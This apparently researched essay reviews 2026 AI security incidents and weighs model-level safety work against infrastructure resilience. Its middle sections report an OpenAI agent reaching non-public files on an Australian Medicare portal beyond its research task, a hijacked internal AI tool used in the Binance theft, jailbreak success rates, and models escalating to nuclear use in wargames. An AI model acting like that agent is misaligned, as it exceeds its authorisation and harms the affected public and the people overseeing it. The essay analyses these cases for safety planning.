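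The thieves hijacked an AI tool that Binance used internally, and it helped them get into the machines of two other engineers. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that this was the only new thing about the theft and that none of the other steps required a model. The incident fits the 2021 worry that insecure systems around an AI could let somebody misdirect it, but it is weak evidence that AI made the theft possible. North Korean groups had been robbing cryptocurrency companies for years, and this one might well have found another way into the same computers.

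The hazard was a skilled group that kept trying. Binance says it stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026. If each attempt has a 1 in 58 chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 58 does is 64%. Exposure was high because an attacker could reach the systems that held the money through the engineers' computers. The vulnerabilities were the company's security software, which missed the malicious program, and a permission that Segal considers too broad.

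Segal's preferred fix is for engineers to run unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual computer, never on their work machine. This takes little effort, and he thinks it would have prevented the whole attack. He is probably right about this attack, but the group had already failed 57 times by other routes and would presumably have kept looking for a way in.

A fast way to cut off access would have worked whatever route the thieves took. The first transfers, which came to almost $400 million, alerted the company, and about $5.9 billion, or 94% of the total, left after that. Binance said it lost valuable time working out special procedures for revoking access during the theft. A procedure written and rehearsed beforehand would have required no new AI research and might have saved more than any other single change, though some of the $5.9 billion would have gone before anyone could act.

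Binance coped better with the aftermath. It worked with other platforms to freeze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of what the thieves took. The company says it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October (EconoTimes, *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign*, 2026). A rich company can recover from a financial loss this way, but a hospital can't make up for a week of missed operations in the same way.

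Segal also points out that an engineer who suspects a fake recruiter has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to his employer that he was looking for another job. Segal doesn't know whether this happened at Binance. He proposes that companies promise in advance that nobody who reports such a mistake will be penalized. Accident researchers have long said much the same about near misses. This is an unusual AI safety measure, but it could easily prevent more harm than a better intrusion detector.

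### Filters, refusals and a head start

Work on the models themselves also had measurable results in 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81% on a hacking test and would have scored 90.5% without the filtering, The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

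The filtering therefore cancelled about a sixth of the increase since the previous model, but it also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Which description matters more depends on whether an attacker can succeed by trying again. If failures are partly due to chance, he can, and with an 81% success rate, at least one of two independent attempts will succeed 96% of the time. Trying again won't help him if the model fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge.

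Filtering probably had only a modest effect because hacking depends on skills that the developer wants to keep. A model that understands programs well enough to repair them can often work out how to break them, even if it has never read about an attack. Filtering also affects all users equally, so a hospital's security team loses the same help as a criminal. Its advantage is that its effect remains after the model is published. Moonshot released the weights in November, and users might have found it easier to remove refusals that the company had trained into the model.

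OpenAI relied more on refusals. In its tests with jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell nearly fivefold. But refusals also had much more to prevent, because without safeguards GPT-5.6 Sol never took over Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run.

How much an 8.5% success rate per try helps an attacker depends on how many answers he needs. If he needs only one and each try is independent, ten tries give him a 59% chance. If he needs 20 and the model judges each one separately, he has practically no chance. But a prompt that works once may keep working, which would greatly improve his chances. OpenAI also monitors high-risk accounts over longer periods, so an attacker may not get ten tries from one account.

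Anthropic took another approach with Claude Mythos Preview. In April it gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. This reduced the hazard temporarily, and its lasting value depended on what the defenders did in the meantime. The approach is hard to place on either side of the argument because it restricts access to a model to give defenders time to secure the systems around it.

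The head start was short. On 9 June, nine weeks after unveiling the model, Anthropic launched another of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use with safeguards. A rival model, GPT-5.5, had also equalled the first Mythos Preview's score on The Last Ones. A software company may be able to write a fix in nine weeks, but a water board with one part-time technician may take much longer to install it.

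In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage at finding them was unclear. Defenders mostly need help finding flaws. A model that is mainly better at exploiting them can still show a company which flaws to fix first, but that is a smaller benefit than the restricted release seemed to offer.

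Nobody has counted the attacks that these three measures prevented. The filtering has the most precise number, but it probably has the smallest effect because attackers can choose other models. The restricted release could have done the most good if users installed the fixes, because a fix protects them from every attacker, whichever model the attacker uses.

### A portal in Australia

In the cases so far, people chose the targets. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that takes actions on its own, got into an Australian government website while doing a health research task. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent reached public and non-public files on a portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The Australian government said the agent had no authorisation to do so. OpenAI's review found no evidence that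 the agent had reached the records of individual patients.

The Medicare portal access happened on 18 June, and OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). That delay is about 130 times GPT-6.2 Astra's median time to take over Zero Energy. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive and described the breach in a speech at the United Nations.

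The hazard here was an agent that went beyond its task, so the case is closer to misalignment than to misuse. Its access to the open internet exposed every site it could reach, and the portal was vulnerable because it let the agent into non-public files. Ability to cope was poor on both sides. The government apparently hadn't noticed the intrusion on its own, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports delays in Canberra as well.

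Most of the public anger concerned the 84-day delay, but earlier notice would have changed little because the direct harm was small. It would have mattered a great deal if the agent had copied patient records or left something behind. OpenAI needed better monitoring if it took weeks to notice what its agent had done, or a duty to report if it noticed quickly and said nothing.

Limiting which websites the agent could use was probably the best way to prevent the breach. Securing the portal would have protected one website. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that three other government systems may have been affected, and a limit on the agent would have protected all four. Such a limit is still a change to the system around the model, because it changes how the company runs the model rather than the model itself, but only an AI developer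 can make it.

The breach also gives modest support to Narayanan and Kapoor's hope that defences against criminals will work against misbehaving AI. A properly secured portal would have kept out both this agent and a thief. But the agent was apparently trying to finish a research task, and an AI that tried harder to get the files might have got past the portal's security.

### A reassuring verdict and its reason

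Whether anyone would notice a more dangerous AI depends partly on the institutions that check. METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026. In October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training.

In terms of the equation, METR thought the risk was low because the hazard was small. That protection disappears as models improve, and GPT-6 Astra's results on Zero Energy show how quickly one dangerous ability can appear. Well-defended hospitals or tested shutdown procedures would keep the risk low for longer, though perhaps not for very long.

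METR also called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. So the reassurance could be false without anyone knowing. The most useful change would be a better way to detect misalignment, and developing one is mostly research on models. The systems around the models can supply the people to use it and the authority to act on what they find.

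Independent access let METR see examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside review can stop a company, or a government that relies on it, from basing decisions on a wrong estimate, though it doesn't by itself make a model safer.

### Competition and conflict

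Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to pausing if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

The argument works with suitable numbers. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 2% if a careful company leads, 4% if a careless one does, and 1% if both slow down. A pause by the careful company alone then doubles the risk, while a joint pause halves it. But this result depends on the careless company taking the lead when the careful one pauses, and on the careful company being right that it is the careful one, which every developer can believe about itself.

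Some critics accepted part of the reasoning. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* magazine that the change was further evidence that society isn't prepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He worried that, without a fixed point at which a company must stop, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A November statement organised by Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety was harsher. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, but they ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they are unlikely to all have had the same objection.

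The decision is decent evidence for structural risk. The Uber crash was a weak example because it involved only one company, while this case involves at least two. In April 2025 OpenAI had written that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Two competitors under similar pressure had therefore made their promises depend on what others did. Nobody has shown that either change led to a more dangerous model, so this is evidence about incentives and not yet about harm. A change that binds all developers at once would matter most, but no single company can make it.

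There is even less evidence on conflict between states. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) draws on workshops with more than 300 people to argue that AI may increase threat, vulnerability and consequence together. AI could make attackers more capable, make complicated systems harder to understand, and leave officials less time to respond. If risk is the product of the three factors, a 50% increase in each would more than triple it. The argument is reasonable, but the workshops did not measure any of the increases.

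The Binance theft bears on international security because UN investigators say North Korea has used much of the cryptocurrency it steals to pay for its ballistic missiles. Binance's ability to replace its customers' assets did not protect the people those missiles threaten. But the money would have been just as useful to North Korea if Binance had never used AI.

In the most relevant experiment, *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of imaginary rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games. No model surrendered or fully gave way in any of them. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. This is worrying, given how much Kennedy valued having time in the Cuban missile crisis.

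But no lives were at stake, and the models may have treated the crisis as a strategy game. The design of the games affects how often players escalate, and 21 games is a small sample. Above all, the models were playing leaders, whereas the 2021 agenda proposed tools to advise leaders. A president can ignore an aggressive adviser, as Kennedy did in 1962. An experiment closer to the proposal would give the same crisis to two groups of experienced officials, only one with an AI adviser, and compare how often each escalated.

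## 2026: where safety effort should go

The 2026 incidents point to many useful tasks, from rehearsing how to cut off access at a company like Binance to limiting which websites an AI agent can visit. But a researcher with a free year, or a government with $50 million, can't decide from the incidents which task to do next. The risk equation doesn't help much either, because it has no term for the time or money a task takes.

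### What to compare

A rough estimate of what an extra piece of work would achieve is

harm prevented = L × r × p × t

where

- L is the harm to expect each year from the danger in question,
- r is the share of that harm that the work would remove if it succeeded,
- p is the chance that the extra effort makes the difference, and
- t is the number of years the result stays useful.

Dividing by the cost makes jobs of different sizes comparable. These terms multiply, although nobody knows L or p with any precision.

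Both the neglectedness of a field and the researcher's knowledge of it affect p. Somebody else would probably have done the work anyway if the field is crowded, and a researcher who doesn't know the field may build something that nobody can use. Slow work reduces t, because a defence that takes four years to build does nothing about an attack in the second year.

The spread of open-weight models also reduces t, the time for which work keeps preventing harm, for some work on models. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda that followed a meeting in May 2026, estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Suppose a developer trains its new model to refuse to help with attacks on hospitals, which prevents $100 million of harm a year while attackers have no equally capable model. If an open-weight model catches up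 after six months, the refusals will have prevented $50 million of harm. Offline backups that prevent $20 million a year but last five years will prevent $100 million.

The developer can repeat the exercise with its next model, so refusals may still be worth the burden, though it recurs each time. The lag may also shrink. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that people can get more out of a weaker model by letting it work for longer. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

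Other work on models lasts longer. Filtering the training data, as Moonshot did, is currently the safeguard that users find hardest to remove after release. Any developer can use a published method for detecting hidden goals, so such a method can also spread along with the models, though careless developers may not use it.

### Are the surroundings neglected?

By a rough count, 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, roughly 600 of them on technical research and the rest on policy and other non-technical work. The professional body ISC2 put the world's cybersecurity workforce at about 5.5 million in 2024, or about 5,000 for every full-time AI safety worker. The research company Gartner forecast that organisations would spend about $240 billion on information security in 2026.

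If 60 technical AI safety researchers moved to cybersecurity, their old field would lose a tenth of its staff and their new one would grow by about 0.001%. If each doubling of a field's staff adds the same amount of progress, an extra person adds value proportional to V/N, where V is the value of progress in that field and N is its current staff. Progress in cybersecurity would then have to be about 9,000 times as valuable as progress in technical AI safety for the move to make sense.

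The size of the cybersecurity workforce doesn't settle the case against the move, because neglect has to be measured separately for each job. Most of the 5.5 million people in cybersecurity guard office networks, reset passwords or check that companies follow security rules. If only 200 people in the world build AI tools that test security fixes for water treatment software, that job has a third as many people as technical AI safety.

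Industrial systems are a plausible place to find neglected safety work. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, argues that office computers and AI models get attention while the systems that run factories and power stations lag far behind. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (2026), from the OT Cyber Coalition, makes a similar case, with 18 recommendations to the US government based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. (OT, or operational technology, means the computers that control physical equipment.) Neither source is neutral, since Lee runs a company that sells security for such equipment and the coalition is an industry group, but their claim is the right kind because it identifies a particular job to be done.

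The 2021 agenda gave machine learning in cyber defence its top grade for neglect, but that grade now looks out of date. The US government has since run an AI Cyber Challenge, in which leading AI companies helped to develop systems that secure critical software. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, report that OpenAI and Anthropic could profit from cyber-defence tools. Companies will probably build tools for banks without safety researchers' help, but they have much less commercial incentive to build them for rural water boards.

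Figures for AI companies' safety work are scarce. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports, so the share doesn't measure the company's total safety effort.

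Funding specifically for resilience was modest at the start of 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* lists a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI and up to £4 million in grants from the UK AI Security Institute. It compares such sums with the $500 billion over four years pledged by backers of the Stargate data centre project. But spending on technical safety research would also look tiny beside Stargate, so the comparison doesn't help anyone choose between technical research and resilience work.

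Funding and the number of researchers may also be changing fast. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 on Alzheimer's disease, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. If a tenth of that went to resilience, it would be well over ten times the British grants. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists protective equipment and indoor air cleaning among its priorities, which are mostly jobs for engineers and public health specialists. AI safety fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate in 2026, more than three times the number of technical researchers in 2025. Not all of them will stay in the field, but anyone who picks a problem because it is neglected should check in a year whether it still is.

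### What the 2026 agendas recommend

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues sort resilience measures by whether they resist a shock, absorb it, help society recover from it, or help society adapt to the next one. For example, a hospital worried about hackers could require a second proof of identity at login, divide its network so an intruder can't reach everything, keep backups offline, and report attacks so other hospitals learn from them.

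Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that there is little evidence such measures work against AI, and their examples come from dangers that didn't involve AI. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, for example, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because road and rail problems kept staff from getting to work. An airport that had spent another million dollars on a stronger runway would have gained very little. The report doesn't make recommendations, so its chapter on resilience lists options without ranking them.

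In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a fourth main area of safety research, alongside assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them. They did so because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention wasn't enough. Those problems are good evidence that prevention has gaps, but not that resilience would fill them.

Their priorities for responding to incidents include repairing software flaws faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and sharing reports of serious incidents, as competing aircraft makers do with accident data. The case for faster repair is the best supported. New models have raised the number of flaws that people find in some critical software by over 1,000%. If a team that used to receive 10 reports a month now receives 110 and can repair only 20, a better tool for finding flaws won't make the software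 safer, but a better way to choose which 20 to repair might.

The Singapore contributors also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. This is slightly awkward for a research agenda, because it suggests a shortage of rules, money and people to apply those methods rather than a shortage of research. The contributors acknowledge this, and add that they don't all agree on how to rank their research goals.

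Goemans and his co-authors, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, look beyond the model for a different reason. After a developer has tested and released a model, people make it more capable without changing the model itself. They can give it more computing time, connect it to tools and other models, or combine it with restricted assets such as classified data. Google's Big Sleep, for example, combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. If more of the danger comes from such additions, the developer's tests and safeguards will catch less of it.

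Goemans and colleagues therefore think the relative returns to work on models "may diminish". Their examples support the claim that additions to a model matter, but don't measure how quickly the returns are falling. Most of their remedies are also close to the model. They would have governments or companies oversee the products people build on it, the organisations that run it, its agents and the cloud computers it uses. They turn to societal resilience last, to handle whatever those measures miss.

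*Load-Bearing*, an agenda for critical infrastructure from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, is mainly about timing. Utilities started connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) see the same pattern in how infrastructure companies are adopting AI, and warn that mistakes will soon be prohibitively expensive to reverse. A water company that installs an AI controller this year can keep its manual valves and the staff who know how to use them. In ten years it may have scrapped the valves, and the staff may have retired. The argument relies on experience with earlier technologies, but it's persuasive because keeping a valve is much cheaper than reinstalling it.

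*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) explains why hazards in the systems around a model still need to be reduced even when the model is good. Rules on trustworthy AI cover a model's accuracy, fairness and documentation, while rules on operational resilience cover whether a bank can keep serving its customers when something fails. A bank could pass every test for trustworthy AI while depending completely on one AI supplier, with no plan for an outage.

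The failure can also be silent. Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications well until the bank starts lending to a new group of customers. The model still responds on time, so an alarm that detects only outages doesn't go off as the decisions get worse. Noticing the problem takes someone who can check whether the model's predictions still match outcomes, and machine learning researchers are well suited to that work.

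In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, told those firms to prepare for attacks that use frontier AI. They said firms should repair flaws faster, check their suppliers' software, replace systems that no longer get security updates, and be able to recover quickly. The authorities judged that current models could already outperform a skilled practitioner at lower cost, but said their statement introduced no new expectations. Issuing the statement costs the government almost nothing and may get a board's attention, but a bank that ignored the existing expectations can probably ignore the statement for a while too.

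These agendas share contributors as well as ideas. Yoshua Bengio helped lead both the international report and the Singapore Consensus, several people wrote for both, and Hendrycks contributed to the Singapore Consensus. Agreement among the agendas should therefore count for less than it would if different people had written each one independently.

Collecting the missing evidence could be a good project for safety researchers, who are used to measuring what models can do. A government could pick 100 of 200 similar water companies at random, help those 100 install security fixes, and have a team attack replicas of all 200 networks with the same AI model. This would keep the hazard constant and measure how much the fixes helped. If the attacks succeeded almost as often against the improved networks as against the others, the government could stop before paying for fixes at thousands more companies.

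### Other professions and alignment research

Other professions already do most of the work of reducing hazards in the systems around models, and they usually know more about it. A hospital's technicians know which machine can't be restarted while a patient is attached to it, which an AI researcher might not think to ask about. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* starts from the view that good solutions will often have little to do with cybersecurity, so specialists in AI and security need to work with the people who keep power, water and hospitals running.

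Supporters of the argument say that people who secure systems such as hospitals need some things only AI specialists can provide, such as a warning of what next year's models will be able to attack. This justifies a fairly small contribution from AI safety researchers. One researcher who explains a new kind of attack to 500 hospital technicians could well achieve more than 500 researchers who each try to secure a hospital.

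A related worry is that this work will dilute alignment research. Goemans and his co-authors acknowledge that diversifying too early could spread resources thin, but they answer that waiting until measures on models have clearly failed would leave everybody unprepared. That is a good reason for somebody to start now, but it doesn't settle who should. A health ministry that pays for hospital backups from its ordinary budget takes nothing from alignment research, while a charity that pays for them by cancelling ten alignment grants removes ten projects from a field of only about 600 people.

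So the objection is much stronger against moving alignment researchers than against hiring electricians. It is also stronger for people who think misaligned AI is the main danger, since a hospital's backups may do little to protect against it.

### Building behind the levee

The geographer Gilbert White described in the 1940s how flood protection could encourage people to settle on flood plains. Suppose a town has 100 houses by a river and a 10% chance of a flood each year, and a flood would do $200,000 of damage to each house. The town's expected loss is $2 million a year. A levee cuts the chance of a flood to 2% and the expected loss to $400,000.

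If people feel safe and build another 500 houses behind the levee, the expected loss rises to $2.4 million, which is more than before. With 300 houses in total, the expected loss is $1.2 million, but a single flood would do $60 million of damage instead of $20 million. The levee would then lower the average loss but make the worst year worse, which could be a bad trade for someone who worries mainly about catastrophes.

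Similarly, a hospital with excellent backups might let AI run more of its equipment, and developers might release capable models sooner. Anthropic's general release of a Mythos-class model nine weeks after it gave defenders early access could be an example. But the public version had extra safeguards, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have waited longer without the defenders' programme.

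The extra houses built behind a levee benefit the people who enjoy living in them, and the extra uses of AI would have benefits too. The town can also build the levee and forbid new houses behind it. Similarly, a rule could forbid AI developers from relaxing their own safeguards just because hospitals have improved theirs. Improving a model creates the same problem as improving its surroundings, because people are tempted to rely on it for more important decisions when it makes fewer mistakes.

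### Who gets the bill

Reducing hazards in the systems around models can also let AI developers pass their costs to everybody else, as Narayanan and Kapoor admitted. The May statement calls on British firms to repair flaws faster, modernise old systems and consider insurance, but it makes no requests of the companies whose models make this work more urgent. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) extends the duty to farmers, small business owners and heads of household. It would be somewhat odd to require farmers to prepare for AI-enabled attacks without requiring the model's developer to help.

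Suppose a developer would earn $500 million from a new model, and its release would force 2,000 hospitals to spend $400,000 each on better security, or $800 million in total. If nobody else gained or lost anything, the release would cost society a net $300 million. The developer would still go ahead, because it would pay none of the $800 million and might earn more by selling the hospitals some of the security.

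Refusing to protect hospitals would be a poor response to this, because patients would suffer for the developer's decision. It seems better to decide separately who does the work and who pays for it. A hospital is the right place to keep its own backups, but the money could still come from a tax on developers or from liability for the harm their models cause. In this example, a developer who had to pay $800 million would cancel the release or find a safer version of the model.

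Liability may work badly for cyberattacks because it would often be hard to prove which model an attacker used. A tax avoids that problem but charges careful and careless developers alike unless the government can tell them apart. Voluntary funding, like the OpenAI Foundation's, avoids both problems and lets the donor choose the amount. The objection is therefore mostly about who pays, and it is true that nobody has arranged for developers to do so.

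### A researcher, a developer and a government

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country loses $1 billion a year to attacks on utilities that use AI. It also faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster from misaligned AI that would do $10 trillion of damage, so the expected harm from misalignment is $10 billion a year. The researcher has one year of her time to spend, and the developer and the government each have $50 million.

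| Actor and job | Yearly harm prevented if it works | Chance the effort makes the difference | Years useful | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher: better detection of misalignment | $100 million | 1% | 3 | $3 million |
| Researcher: tool to test utilities' security fixes | $50 million | 2% | 2 | $2 million |
| Developer: large programme to detect misalignment | $500 million | 20% | 3 | $300 million |
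| Developer: help utilities install fixes | $100 million | 60% | 4 | $240 million |
| Government: grants for alignment research | $200 million | 20% | 3 | $120 million |
| Government: backups and manual controls for utilities | $300 million | 80% | 5 | $1,200 million |

The researcher should work on detection, but by a small margin. If a utility has already agreed to use her tool, the chance that it makes a difference might rise from 2% to 10%. The tool would then be worth $10 million, more than three times as much as the detection work. If she thinks the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the detection work is worth $30 million, which again makes it the better choice. Her decision therefore depends on the chance of a disaster, which she can't easily determine, and on whether a utility will use her tool. She should probably call the utility first, since that would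 settle the second question.

The argument won't much change what most current alignment researchers should work on, because they know few utilities and would need a year or two to learn what the technicians there know. It could easily change the choice for someone who used to write software for power stations.

The developer's two jobs are close in value, and which is better depends on what the government does. If the government already pays for the fixes, the chance that the developer's money makes the difference might fall from 60% to 10%, which would cut the value of the help from $240 million to $40 million. Outsiders can't replace the developer's work on its own unreleased models, because they don't have the same access. For the same reason, they can't replace its work on limiting its own agents and protecting its model weights, which is work on the systems around models. If the developer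 hasn't properly limited its agents and protected its weights, those tasks should come before anything in the table.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) simulates a developer that diverts some computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on. This cut the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51% in a dangerous scenario and from 25% to 14% in a milder one. Also diverting computing power from research on new capabilities lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point. The reductions depend on Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research makes AI safer. The simulation suggests that a developer could reduce risk a lot by doing more safety research, but it doesn't include hospitals or utilities, so it can't show whether helping them would reduce risk more.

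The government should pay for the backups. Under these assumptions they are worth ten times as much as the grants, largely because the government can reach every utility and the backups don't depend on a research breakthrough. They would also help after a storm or a faulty software update, a benefit the table leaves out. But if the yearly chance of a misalignment disaster is 1 in 100, the grants are worth as much as the backups, $1,200 million.

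A government can also make rules for all the developers in its country at once, which neither the researcher nor the developer can do. A sensible first rule would require developers to report serious incidents within days, given that Australia waited 84 days to hear about its Medicare portal. This would cost far less than $50 million.
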